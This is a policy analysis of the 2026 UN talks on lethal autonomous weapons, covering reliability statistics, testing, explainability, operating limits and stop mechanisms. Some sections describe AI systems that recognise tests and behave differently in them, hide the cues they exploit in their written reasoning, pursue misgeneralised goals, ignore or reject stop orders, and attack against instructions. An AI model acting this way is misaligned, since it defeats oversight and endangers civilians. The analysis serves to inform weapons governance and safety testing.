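| Explainability | How well people understand what produces a given behaviour | Changing the supposed cause to see if the behaviour changes | Causes that nobody thought of changing |

### Records good enough for a replay

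A good log lets investigators replay an attack on a computer. For a drone with a learned recogniser, it would contain the sensor's images, the exact version of the software, the crew's settings and orders with their times, and the label the recogniser gave each object. With the same weights and the same image, the recogniser should produce the same label. If the labels differ, investigators can look for a damaged computer or a gap in the records. If they match, the computer worked, and the cause is either what the recogniser learned or a false image from the sensor. To tell these apart, investigators need a second source, such as the results of the sensor's last inspection.

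An army could measure traceability by picking 100 past missions at random and asking a team that had no part in them to reproduce each one. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, the ICRC understood the chair's August wording to apply all four terms to a system's effects as well as its functioning. On that reading, the log must also show what the strike destroyed. A drone that explodes on impact cannot film this, so the army would have to send another aircraft or wait for reports from the ground.

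The main practical limit is that the recorder can be lost. A one-way attack drone destroys its own memory when it strikes, so its records survive only if it transmits them first, and jamming can prevent that. Investigators could still read the object-recognition code in the wreckage of the Russian drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia, but an army can't count on recovering wreckage from enemy territory.

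Systems built on general-purpose models need fuller logs. These models usually generate text partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to different actions on a second run. The army could not reproduce the mission from the instructions alone, so it has to save every output too.

Britain included records of the training data in its account of traceability. If engineers discover that one type of drone relies on treelines, they can also use these records to find other weapons trained on the same pictures.

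### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an army tests its drone 3,000 times and sees no failures. If the trials are independent and the probability of failure in each is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. With 3,000 trials, 3/*n* is 0.1%. The army can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a drone with a higher rate would get through all 3,000 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time.

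The result applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If the army tested in summer, it has no results for snow. Suppose snow lies on the ground in 2% of real attacks and causes the recogniser to pick the wrong target half the time. The true failure rate is then at least 2% × 50% = 1%, ten times the limit the army correctly calculated for summer conditions. In 3,000 real attacks, the drone would hit about 30 wrong targets.

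Choosing the trials better would help a great deal, but running more of the same kind would not. If snow had appeared in the tests as often as in real attacks, just 300 trials would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. If someone had thought to fly the drone over snow, five such flights would have had a 97% chance.

Trials are often less independent than they look. If all 3,000 flights took place at ten sites, and the recogniser's mistakes depend mainly on the landscape, the army has closer to ten observations than 3,000. Even if there were no problems at those ten sites, there could still be problems at up to 26% of all sites, at the same level of confidence.

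A failure rate also depends on what else is in the area. A recogniser might correctly identify 95% of rocket launchers and mistake 1% of other vehicles for launchers. On a test range with 100 launchers and 100 other vehicles, it would on average select 95 launchers and one other vehicle, so 99% of its strikes would be correct. In a valley with five launchers and 1,000 other vehicles, the same recogniser would select about five launchers and ten other vehicles, so about two-thirds of its strikes would be wrong.

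Nottingham University complained that "adequately reliable", the wording of the 3 September draft, gave no standard. A usable standard would have to state the conditions, the kind of mistake, the highest acceptable rate and the required confidence. For example, an army could require 95% confidence that no more than one strike in 1,000 on winter farmland hits something other than a launcher. The standard would also have to state what the rate is counted against, because one wrong strike per 1,000 strikes is a much stricter limit than one wrong label per 1,000 vehicles.

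### Why copies fail together

The CCW's amended mines protocol already sets a numerical reliability standard. At most 10% of mines may fail to self-destruct, and at most one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The second limit relies on a backup, as a mine that fails to self-destruct must deactivate itself, for example when an essential battery runs down. If one mine in ten fails to self-destruct, the backup may fail in at most one in 100 of those, since 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000.

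This design makes the standard relatively easy to test. To show a failure rate of one in 1,000 directly, a manufacturer would need to test about 3,000 mines without a failure. But a jammed detonator is largely unrelated to a battery that lasts too long, so the manufacturer can test the two mechanisms separately and multiply their failure rates. That would take roughly 30 tests of the first and 300 of the second, all without a failure. It is also easy to agree on what counts as a failure, because testers can check whether a mine still works on day 121.

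Multiplying error rates can give a badly wrong result for learned software. Suppose an army adds a second recogniser to its drone, and the drone may fire only if both recognisers see a launcher. If each mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for launchers and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same vehicle only once in 10,000 times. If both learned from the same pictures and picked up the same false cue, they may be wrong about mostly the same vehicles, and the combined error rate would stay close to 1%. A second recogniser is a much better backup if it uses another kind of sensor and different training data, though a false cue present in both datasets could still mislead both.

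The same problem affects a whole fleet. If 200 drones each have a 1% failure rate and fail separately, as worn parts mostly do, the army should expect about two failures when it sends out all 200, and the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 25,000. If the failures come from snow, as in the earlier example, the average is the same, but nothing goes wrong on 98% of days and about 100 drones attack the wrong target on the remaining 2%.

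Mechanical parts can also fail together, as when a factory delivers a bad batch of fuses. Engineers can usually limit the damage by mixing batches or inspecting samples. Identical copies of a program all have the same flaws, so no batch is safer than another. A standard for learned weapons would therefore need to limit simultaneous failures as well as the average failure rate.

### Predicting the output and predicting the effects

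In one narrow sense, a recogniser with fixed weights is almost perfectly predictable. An engineer who has the picture and a copy of the software can run it and see the label. The crew doesn't have the picture before the attack, but they know the search area, the time of day and the type of target. From these they have to forecast what the drone will destroy, which depends on both the software and who happens to drive through the area.

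A weapon's effects can be predictable even when its behavior isn't, and vice versa. A drone that searches at random over a sea where the only ship is an enemy warship takes an unpredictable path, but its effect is easy to forecast. A drone with a fixed route and thoroughly tested software may still have unpredictable effects over a busy market town.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), an early paper on this subject by Arthur Holland Michel for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes technical predictability, which is whether a system performs as it did in testing, from operational predictability, which is whether people can anticipate its individual actions. A system that never fails can still surprise its users, because its actions depend on surroundings they cannot fully know. Users of a weapon also have to anticipate which people and objects its actions will harm.

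An army can measure predictability by asking crews for written forecasts. Before each of 100 trial missions, the crew writes down what the drone will probably attack and how confident they are. If the forecasts they were 90% sure of come true about 90% of the time, their confidence is justified. But a crew could achieve this by writing down the drone's average error rate every time, which would not help them decide whether to launch on a particular day. Useful forecasts must also give higher risks to the kinds of mission that go wrong more often.

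### Correct forecasts of the wrong goal

An observer may forecast a system's behavior perfectly and still be wrong about what the system is doing. One agent was trained on video-game levels where the coin was always at the end, and it learned to run to the end rather than to seek the coin. In those levels, it would have passed any test of reliability or predictability, and an observer who believed it was seeking the coin would have forecast every run correctly.

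Such tests provide no evidence about which goal the agent learned. If an engineer initially sees a 10% chance that the agent is heading for the end of the level and not the coin, 3,000 successful runs leave that estimate at 10%, because both goals lead to the same behaviour in every run. A single level with the coin in the middle could show which goal the agent learned, but this test is hard to think of because the engineer has to imagine the wrong goal first.

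A system with a wrong goal may become very predictable once people know about the goal, even if the system hasn't improved. A simple ranking of objects predicted most of the agents' choices in Brown and Young's mazes. A drone that attacks every warm vehicle beside a forest would be even easier to predict. Israel's proposal that LAWS should select targets in a "sufficiently predictable and reliable manner" would rule out this drone only because it also requires reliability.

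Predictability still helps in such a case, because a commander who can forecast the mistake can avoid it. The fire engine is in most danger when the drone's behaviour follows a rule that nobody has noticed.

### The dispute over "realistic" simulations

The July draft had a provision on testing in the same paragraph as the four terms. In its August working paper, the ICRC described the provision as requiring tests in "realistic and variable operational environments" and asked states to keep it. Testing is the most direct way to find out whether a weapon is predictable or reliable, so the wording of this provision matters more now that the four terms are apparently gone from the adopted report.

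The chair's August suggestions left out both adjectives. According to the United Nations transcript, he told delegates on 2 September that earlier changes had limited testing to simulations so that no battleground would become a testing ground. He also thought the text had to avoid ambiguity about what makes a simulation realistic.

Several delegations wanted the word "realistic" restored. Ireland argued that purely virtual simulations would not be enough to establish how a system performs in changing situations. In the afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, Mexico said that the limitations of these systems and possible algorithmic bias require tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Ukraine said that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Australia thought that realistic simulations give people confidence in a system and inform their judgement.

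Other delegations looked for a more exact phrase:

| Proposal on 2 September | Test conditions | Likely effect on the drone that relies on treelines |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Simulations "in the operational environment" | Forests included if the army expects to fight near them |
| ICRC | Simulations representative of the expected environment "to the extent feasible" | Forests included, but perhaps few civilian vehicles beside them |
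| United Arab Emirates | Simulations of anticipated operational conditions | Depends on what the army anticipates |
| Utrecht University | "Representative and anticipated" environments, with simulation as one method | Forests included, in simulation or on a test range |
| Britain | Simulations only "when necessary" | None, if the army has other evidence that it considers sufficient |

Russia's phrase could mean a simulation of the battlefield or an exercise held on it. Brazil had wanted to keep "realistic" but could accept the chair's text, and it warned against any change suggesting that armies might test LAWS in real operations. A day later, according to the United Nations transcript, Russia proposed "realistic simulations in the expected operational environments", which restored "realistic" but was still ambiguous. Ireland's and Brazil's concerns are compatible, because an army can fly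 a drone over real vehicles and trees on a test range where nobody is fighting.

Belgium, India, Panama and Singapore supported the ICRC's formulation, which would have clearly improved on the August text. For learned errors, however, the more important lost word was "variable". Utrecht University's delegate warned that without it the text would allow tests in a narrow range of environments that do not reflect how armies will use the system. Even a highly detailed simulation of one valley tests the system in only one environment.

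Even representative tests can miss failures in rare scenes. If a civilian vehicle stands beside a forest in only one attack in 1,000, then 3,000 representative trials will contain about three such scenes, and a recogniser that gets such scenes wrong half the time has about a one in five chance of making no mistakes on them. Engineers therefore have to include rare scenes much more often than they occur, then adjust the results to calculate the overall failure rate. The term "variable" comes closer to requiring this than "realistic" or "representative".

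Simulated pictures can also differ from camera pictures in ways people hardly notice, such as cleaner edges or less sensor noise. A recogniser may rely on those details, so good results in simulation still need to be confirmed with real sensors. Italy's condition that a system be tested before its employment is therefore sensible, because the final check has to happen on the version soldiers will use.

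### When the system recognises the test

The delegations discussed realism in terms of how closely a test matches the battlefield. For software that plans missions, realism also matters because the software may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Software that only labels pictures is much less likely to do this, since it has no information about the purpose of the exercise and no plan to adapt.

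General-purpose models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one random example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. The newer models that Järviniemi and colleagues studied in 2026 also showed signs of recognising tests.

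The rule of three assumes that each trial is a fair sample of the system's behaviour in service. That assumption fails if the system recognises simulations and behaves differently in them. Suppose a mission-planning system obeys every order to stop when it recognises a simulation but ignores one order in ten otherwise. If it recognises 95% of simulations, it will fail to recognise 150 of 3,000 trials and ignore about 15 orders. The army would discover the problem but measure a failure rate of 0.5%, one twentieth of the true figure. If the system recognises 99.9% of simulations, it will fail to recognise only about three trials, and there is a 73% chance that the army sees no failures.

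These figures also show why testing is still worthwhile. A system has to recognise nearly every simulation to hide a common failure, and varied tests make this harder. Engineers can replay recorded missions instead of invented ones, or they can tell the system in some runs that an exercise is real and in others that it is a drill, then compare its behaviour. A large difference would be a reason not to trust the test results. A small difference is weaker evidence that the results can be trusted, because the system may not treat either statement as true.

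"Realistic" could cover this problem on a generous reading, since a simulation is unrealistic in an important way if the system being tested recognises it as fake. "Representative" fits less well, because a simulation may copy a landscape perfectly and still contain clues that the combat isn't real. Neither word would lead an army to check whether a system can recognise a test unless its engineers already knew that this could happen.

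### How far to trust an explanation

An explanation has to suit the person who receives it. On 2 September Britain proposed that a system's performance, behaviour and outputs should be explainable to the people who make decisions about its development and use, according to the United Nations transcript. A developer needs to know which features of a picture the recogniser relies on. A commander does not need this detail but must know that the drone is unsafe near forests. Stop Killer Robots similarly asked that morning for users to have an "adequate functional understanding" of systems, according to the same transcript.

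A common way to explain a recogniser's label is a heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that most affected the label. For the fire engine, a good map would highlight the trees, and an engineer could quickly see that something was wrong. But a heat map does not show which rule the recogniser applies to the parts it highlights. It may highlight both the trees and the vehicle without showing how they work together, or highlight the vehicle without showing that the recogniser has confused a ladder with a launch tube.

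An engineer can check an explanation by changing what it identifies as the cause. If the map suggests that the trees produced the label "launcher", the engineer can paint them out and run the picture again. If the explanation is right, the label should change, whereas painting out an equally large patch of sky should leave it the same. Shaya's experiments with radar pictures worked on this principle. An explanation that passes many such checks is useful for forecasting, but one that fails them may be worse than none because it gives people false confidence.

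The reasoning that a model writes down before it acts can leave out its real reasons, so models that reason in words may be harder to understand than they seem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

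The team then trained a model in six environments where it could earn reward by following hints to wrong answers. It learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments it mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. An investigator who read only the model's reasoning would usually have found no sign of what it was exploiting. This resembles the problem of a mission score that rewards the wrong thing. The models dated from early 2025 and were answering quiz questions, so the percentages are weak evidence about a military system built today, but they do show that a plausible explanation needs independent checking.

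France is therefore reasonable to say that total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary, but this leaves open how much is enough. One workable requirement would be that an explanation correctly predicts what the system does when someone changes the scene. Engineers could test this without tracing every calculation in a network with millions of weights.

That requirement still has a gap, because engineers can only change features they have thought of, and a network may rely on one no human would notice, such as a pattern of noise from a particular camera. A hundred successful checks on turrets and trees would not reveal that reliance.

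### The terms applied to the four test cases

Each of the four cases calls for a different term, and the term needs a suitable qualifier to be of practical use.

| Case | Most useful term | Necessary qualifier | When it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator error | Traceability | Records include what the crew entered | After the strike |
| Malfunction | Reliability | "Adequately", with a maximum failure rate and regular inspections | Before use |
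| Learned error | Predictability of effects | In the surroundings where the army will use the drone | Before use, if the tests cover them |
| Goal-directed misbehaviour | Predictability of functioning | In all foreseeable conditions, including an order to stop | Before use, if the system behaves in tests as it would in war |

The drone with the swapped coordinates worked reliably, and anyone who knew those coordinates could have predicted its effects. Only the log helps much, because it shows that the crew entered the wrong numbers. Traceability could miss this error if it covers only the origin of the data and the software's decision logic, and not the crew's commands.

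Reliability suits the worn sensor, as it suits mines, because people can easily agree on what counts as a failure. The word "adequately" causes little difficulty here, since engineers can say what the sensor has to be adequate for.

In the treeline example, "adequately" alone is too weak, since an army could point to excellent results from open country. Australia's qualifier, which ties predictability to human judgement and compliance with IHL, would rule out relying on those results. Explainability might allow an engineer to find the false cue on a heat map before the drone flew. Reliability trials would reveal it only if they included civilian vehicles beside trees.

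Australia's qualifier is less suitable for the system that continues its mission after a ceasefire, because the system's strikes on launchers in an empty desert may not violate IHL. Nottingham University's phrase "foreseeable conditions of use" fits better, since a ceasefire is foreseeable.

Testing whether a system obeys orders to stop takes more than a few demonstrations. If it obeys 25 orders out of 25, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it ignores fewer than one order in 1,000, an army would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. The army would have to give the orders at different stages of different missions, including just before a strike, when the system would lose the most points by stopping.

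## Operating limits, changes to the system and the ability to stop it

Testing can show how often a weapon stops when ordered to, but an army also needs ways to limit the damage when the weapon doesn't stop. The draft's measures for human judgement and control are the closest it comes to providing these. In the December 2025 version by the GGE on LAWS, the measures included a responsible chain of command, limits on how and where a weapon operates, a ban on the system changing its own mission, and a way to deactivate it. Some of these work whatever causes the failure, but others depend on the software that has failed.

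### How the measures changed in 2026

| Measure | December 2025 | Drafts of 1 to 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General requirement | "human judgement and control" | "control and human judgment", with control direct or indirect |
| Chain of command | Includes a human assessment of legal obligations and regard for ethics | Same elements, split into two measures on 3 September |
| Operating limits | Types of targets, duration, area, number of engagements | Types of targets, duration, area |
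| Perimeter | A defined perimeter, and military objects only | No separate measure |
| Changes by the system | No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning" | No "substantial", later no "material", change unless a human executes or authorises it |
| Stopping the system | Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Timely deactivation or neutralisation |

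The July draft still included the number of engagements. In its 1 September statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to keep it. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC also wanted it back, but the chair did not mention restoring it when he presented his revised draft two days later. The adopted text also dropped the reference to ethical considerations, Human Rights Watch reports.

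Delegations also disagreed about whether states must follow the list. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 1 September, the ICRC called the measures a minimum baseline that states cannot treat as optional, and pointed out that they are already very general and set no maximum area or time. Canada, Australia and Israel read them as measures that a state chooses according to the circumstances, and Israel wanted the list to begin with "can include, where appropriate". Norway praised the chair's opening sentence because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording helped with consensus, but it would let a state field a weapon that nobody can recall and argue that its other measures were sufficient. Switzerland could accept the draft but thought the group had reduced the practical measures considerably, "perhaps already too much".

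### Control by people or by the machine

The change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment" means that "human" no longer modifies "control". Israel supported the change because the older phrase could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously. Pakistan objected that only people can set an area, limit the duration or keep the ability to deactivate a weapon. It warned that the new phrase could be read to mean that "a machine could control itself".

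Finland showed in the same debate that this reading is a real possibility. It noted that every weapon has a point after which people can no longer abort an attack, but said that with LAWS the "onboard intelligence and self-control of the system" can still do so. This could save lives if a drone's camera detects a school bus at the last second. But it would not help if the drone's recognition software had misclassified the bus as a rocket launcher, because the same software would have to detect the error.

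The United States had tried to avoid the word "control". In March it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Pakistan replied in September that care is a standard of conduct, while capacity is an ability to act. A commander could study the forecasts carefully, launch the weapon in good faith and still have no means of stopping it. Pakistan feared that the chair's wording would also allow this, because it seemed to let a determination made before the attack replace control during it.

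Ireland proposed that people must remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the system's operation. Singapore replied that air defences may have only seconds to react, too little time for a person to intervene. Norway took the proposal to mean that people must be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one, not that they must have constant control. This interpretation would suit a drone that spends hours searching, because circumstances can change while it is in the air.

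### What limits can do

The ICRC insists on the measures, but it thinks IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack and does not always require direct control over the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2025) also accepted that absolute human control is unnecessary. Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, goes further and argues that limits set in advance can preserve control and responsibility even when nobody supervises a weapon as it selects and attacks targets.

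A good test of this argument is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles an area looking for a target and destroys itself by flying into it. Suppose a crew allows one to search for rocket launchers for one hour in a 10 km by 10 km area, and its target-recognition software has the familiar fault of treating a treeline as a sign of a launcher.

The munition flies at 100 km/h, and its camera covers a strip 500 metres wide, so in an hour it can search 50 square kilometres, half the box. If 60 civilian vehicles are parked beside trees, spread evenly across the box, the munition will pass about 30 of them in that hour. If the recogniser mistakes 2% of such vehicles for launchers, each independently, and the munition finds no real launcher first, it has a 45% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle.

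Cutting the hour to 30 minutes would lower that chance to 26%, while a five-hour flight over similar country would raise it to 95%. So the time limit is useful, and with a single warhead the munition can hit at most one wrong target. But the chance of a mistake remains 2% for each vehicle it passes, because the limits don't change the recogniser. If the army sends 20 such munitions to 20 similar boxes, it should expect about nine wrong strikes, all within the limits. A limit on the scale of the whole operation could reduce that total, but the draft sets no figure.

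The crew could prevent the mistake entirely by putting the box over open desert, but they would need to know that forests are a problem. A crew that doesn't know this will put the box where it expects launchers, which may well be near trees.

The limit on target types is the weakest protection against a learned error. The crew has already restricted the munition to rocket launchers, but it still attacks a fire engine because the recogniser labels the fire engine a launcher. The ICRC wanted to restore an earlier restriction to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks. This would exclude objects that become targets through their use, such as a school that soldiers use as a barracks. Excluding them would reduce the risk that a target has become civilian again by the time of the attack, but the recogniser would still have to identify the tank correctly.

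A limit on the number of engagements matters little for a munition with one warhead, but more for a drone with four missiles. If the drone needs the crew's permission after each attack, they may see, before the second missile is launched, that the first hit a fire engine. Norway called such a limit a very practical way to keep a weapon's actions in line with its commanders' intentions. It accepted that "scale of operation" covers the number of engagements, but wanted the guidance to be concrete. Denmark welcomed the deletion of the explicit reference to the number of engagements.

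### What enforces the limits

Wood's argument requires limits that hold even if the weapon's software misbehaves. The one-hour limit holds if the battery lasts only an hour, but the battery does not keep the munition inside the box. If only the route-planning software enforces the box, the reliable limit is the area the munition could reach in an hour, which is anywhere within 100 km of its launch point. That area is about 31,400 square kilometres, or 314 times the box.

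Engineers can reduce this dependence by adding a separate navigation unit that disarms the warhead outside the box. The unit needs only simple, hand-written rules and has no mission score to raise. But it needs accurate position data, and an enemy who sends false satellite signals could make it put the box in the wrong place.

With such a unit, the limits also cap the harm from goal-directed misbehaviour. If a ceasefire begins ten minutes into the flight and the munition continues despite the order to stop, it can fly for only 50 more minutes and cannot attack outside the box. But one strike after a ceasefire may be enough to restart the fighting, and the draft's limits would not prevent that strike.

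### When the system changes its own mission

The clause on changes by the system describes one form of loss of control fairly directly. Suppose a mission-planning system earns points for each launcher destroyed and extends its own search area because there are more launchers across the boundary. The search area is a mission parameter and no human approved the change, so the clause applies whether the cause was a badly chosen score, a programming fault or something else.

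The December draft required states to ensure that a system "cannot" make significant changes on its own. Neither good behaviour in tests nor a written instruction to stay inside the area would meet that standard. Engineers could meet it by storing the parameters where the learned software can read but not alter them, and by having a separate component check each attack against them.

The clause does much less about faults that are already present when the weapon enters service. Suppose engineers finish training the munition's recogniser in March, the army tests it in May, and in September the munition hits a fire engine beside a forest. The recogniser's weights had not changed since March, and the munition had not altered its parameters. It was still searching for launchers, in the same area and for the same hour. A ban on learning in the field would have left the fault in place.

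The ceasefire case is almost the reverse of what the clause forbids. The crew changes the mission by ordering it to end, but the system continues the original mission. The clause does not require a system to accept changes that people make.

Even so, there are good reasons to stop a weapon learning in combat. If a fleet's software treated pictures of whatever its munitions hit as new examples of launchers, one strike on a fire engine could make another more likely. Fixed weights also mean that the army uses the version it tested, but they do not guarantee constant behaviour, as Vaid's experiments with groups of agents showed.

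By 1 September, the clause may no longer have mentioned machine learning. Belgium described the part about a human executing or authorising a change as the end of the sentence, whereas in December the sentence had ended with the machine-learning phrase. The chair had dropped "while active in an operational context", which is not in the December version. Denmark welcomed this deletion. It widens the clause to cover changes made outside an operation, such as when a system retrains itself overnight in a depot.

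### Disputes over who may authorise a change

Belgium worried that "a human" could mean anyone. For example, a weapon might propose a new target area to an employee of its manufacturer, who approves it without knowing what is happening on the battlefield. Belgium wanted the text to require "a human operating the system".

Other states thought the clause too strict. The United States objected to it on practical and legal grounds. China feared that it ruled out reliable authorisation in advance and could require people to control a weapon throughout its use. Israel argued that lawful updates may take place within preset limits without anyone approving them in real time, and proposed forbidding only changes made "in a way that would violate IHL".

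Israel's wording would make the clause much harder to enforce. A separate component can easily check whether a munition has left a 10 km box, but it cannot easily check whether leaving the box would be lawful, because that depends on who is outside it and what the attack would achieve. If no person is available to decide, the decision falls to the software the clause is meant to restrain.

The chair kept the idea of human authorisation in his draft of 3 September but replaced "substantially" with "material", which he considered less ambiguous, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that day. The term still needs a standard for what counts as material, because extending a search area by 100 metres may be immaterial over open sea but very material if a hospital is 50 metres outside the original area.

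Before the report was adopted, Türkiye recorded how it understood the clause, by then numbered paragraph 36(d). According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye considers that the paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". On this view, a drone may change course to avoid a storm or an incoming missile without further human approval.

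That is a natural reading of a clause about changing parameters, and without it the clause would make many autonomous weapons useless. But the clause's effect depends on how much the human authorises at the start. If a commander tells a system to destroy launchers anywhere in a province until further notice, the system has little need to change its parameters, and the clause barely restricts it. Self-protection needs particular care because a system that learns to block enemy interference might also reject a genuine order to stop if it classifies the order as an enemy signal. Türkiye's statement does not address that situation, and an army would be sensible to bar the system from protecting itself against the army's own stop mechanism.

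### Ways to stop a weapon

The December measure allowed deactivation by an order from the crew, a timer that disarms the warhead, or self-destruction. Because it used the words "and/or", a munition that destroys itself after an hour would have met the measure even if nobody could recall it before then. The ICRC's proposals contain a similar choice. *The Law and LAWS*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, summarises them as requiring either effective human intervention or a self-destruct function.

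Self-destruction limits how long a misbehaving weapon remains dangerous, but only an order that arrives in time can stop the munition from attacking the fire engine in its tenth minute of operation. By September the draft referred to deactivating or neutralising a weapon in a timely manner, without the "and/or". A timer could still satisfy that wording, depending on what "timely" refers to.

The United States wanted to remove "timely", since IHL sets no general time limits on weapons. It proposed measures, "to the extent feasible", to neutralise or deactivate a LAWS that no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated. The wording comes from the CCW's amended mines protocol, and it suits a mine that is no longer needed better than a drone that behaves in unintended ways. A munition that mistakes fire engines for launchers may still be serving its purpose, because it could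 find a real launcher next, so the wording might not cover it.

But the United States proposed a second measure that would have been more useful against loss of control. States would take feasible measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack, or otherwise to "monitor and intervene" in a weapon's operation. The December list did not mention monitoring. A stop button is of little use if the crew has no video from the munition and learns only after the strike that it hit a fire engine.

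China preferred requiring developers to build in deactivation and self-destruction mechanisms "as needed". Developers would have had to consider these mechanisms before the weapon was finished, but they would also have decided whether a particular weapon needed one.

Whether a stop order works also depends on how the weapon receives it. If the order is another input to the learned software, it takes effect only if the software acts on it, and training may have led the software not to. Claude Mythos 5, for example, sometimes attacked despite an instruction not to. A stop signal that goes straight to a switch on the warhead's power supply does not depend on what the software has learned. It works whether the cause is a learned error, a score that penalises stopping or an ordinary programming fault, provided that the switch works and the software cannot override it.

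### When the enemy jams the link

When an enemy jams a weapon's communications, no order can reach the weapon. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance what it does when it loses contact.

China told the group that some small lethal autonomous weapons systems deactivate automatically when disconnected. This keeps people in control in one sense, since the weapon can attack only while they are able to stop it. But an enemy can defeat every such weapon by jamming its connection.

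A weapon that loses contact could also carry on, as some Russian drones do once they have locked on to a target. Resistance to jamming is one of the main military reasons for giving weapons autonomy, and governments want to protect it. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 2 September, Türkiye asked that the draft's measures against bias not discourage AI models that can withstand jamming. The ability to stop a weapon, which the draft provides for, may therefore be missing under jamming, when the army bought the weapon to work in those conditions.

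An intermediate design could let a munition keep flying but not attack, or let it attack only within five minutes of its last contact. Neither the December measure nor the September wording specifies which of these options to use.

| Measure | If the recogniser has learned a false cue | If planning software ignores orders | If the enemy jams the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | Helps if someone knows about the fault | Needs a separate way to stop the weapon | Orders may not arrive |
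| Limit on target types | Fails, because the recogniser applies it | Works only with an independent check | No direct effect |
| One-hour limit | Caps the harm | Caps the harm if a battery or separate timer enforces it | Still works |
| 10 km box | Caps the harm | Caps the harm if a separate unit enforces it | Works if the unit still knows its position |
| No changes by the system | Does not help, because nothing changes | Prevents a larger mission, but not a refusal to stop | Still works if built into the weapon |
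| Order to stop | Works if someone notices in time | Works through a separate switch | Fails |
| Automatic stop on loss of contact | Works only once contact is lost | Works through a separate switch | Works |

Unlike the other measures, the chain of command organises people rather than machines. In the ceasefire case it works as intended, and the right commander gives the order at the right time, but the system does not carry it out. A clear chain of command also helps to establish who should answer for the result, but it does not prevent further attacks.

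### Legal reviews before use

Limits and stop mechanisms apply once a weapon is in use. In a legal review, a state checks before adopting a weapon whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires this review when a party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon.

Lawyers reviewing the drone that relies on treelines would depend on the engineers' test results. If the tests included civilian vehicles near forests, the lawyers could approve the drone for open country and forbid it elsewhere. If the engineers tested it only in open country, the lawyers might follow the procedure correctly and still approve it without that condition, because legal judgement can't make up for missing test results.

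As with the ban in paragraph 32, the reviewers might find nothing unlawful about a system that ignores orders to stop if it is used against launchers in an empty desert. But careful reviewers would probably approve it only for short missions or with a separate off switch.

Under the December draft, states "should" conduct reviews in addition to meeting their legal obligations. The chair later followed the wording of Article 36 more closely. The United States, which has not joined the Protocol, objected to "must" and to reviews "across the life cycle", and wanted the text to refer to "new" weapons, as Article 36 does. Türkiye, also outside the Protocol, wanted to use "should" and delete the phrase about study, development, acquisition or adoption. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text does not refer to development, so Türkiye may have succeeded in getting that phrase removed.

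It did not succeed on the first. In its statement of 4 September, Türkiye listed the paragraph on reviews among those that use "must", and added that each state conducts reviews according to its own obligations. The December draft encouraged every state to review its weapons. On Türkiye's interpretation, the final version requires reviews only from states that already have a duty to conduct them, so it may be weaker for some governments despite its stronger verb.

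### Retraining and software updates

A weapon that uses machine learning can change after its review without looking any different. The December draft called for a further review of modifications with a "significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Pakistan thought this mattered more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. Stop Killer Robots had wanted to delete "significant" because states could interpret it too permissively. By September the threshold was "substantial", and the United Arab Emirates wanted to keep a threshold so that minor changes would not automatically need a review.

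Russia wanted to delete the provision on modifications because it thought a proper legal review already covers them. That depends on whether a recogniser the army already owns counts as a new weapon after retraining, which may change its behaviour. The United States pointed out that states review new weapons, so without the provision, a government could easily conclude that an update needs no review.

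The American alternative would have said that states should review a modification if it "could" make all use of the weapon unlawful or substantially change the circumstances in which its use is lawful. The word "could" is helpful because engineers often don't know what an update has done until they test it. This version would cover a recogniser that becomes unsafe near forests. It is less clear whether it would cover retraining that makes a mission planner ignore orders to stop. The December wording would cover that retraining because it affects how the system engages targets.

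The chair said on 3 September that he now used "material" throughout the text, so the threshold for reviews probably became a "material impact". This threshold is hard to apply. Suppose engineers retrain a recogniser with winter pictures, then run the old and new versions on the same 50,000 stored images. The labels differ on 400 of them. The new version corrects 200 mistakes and makes 200 new ones, so overall accuracy is unchanged. But if 150 of the new mistakes are ambulances labelled as launchers, the change is clearly material, and an army that looked only at the accuracy score would not know that it needed a review.

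Small updates can also add up. If each of 20 updates changes 0.5% of the labels, none may seem material, but together they could change up to 10%. The army should compare each new version with the last one the lawyers reviewed, not only with the version before it.

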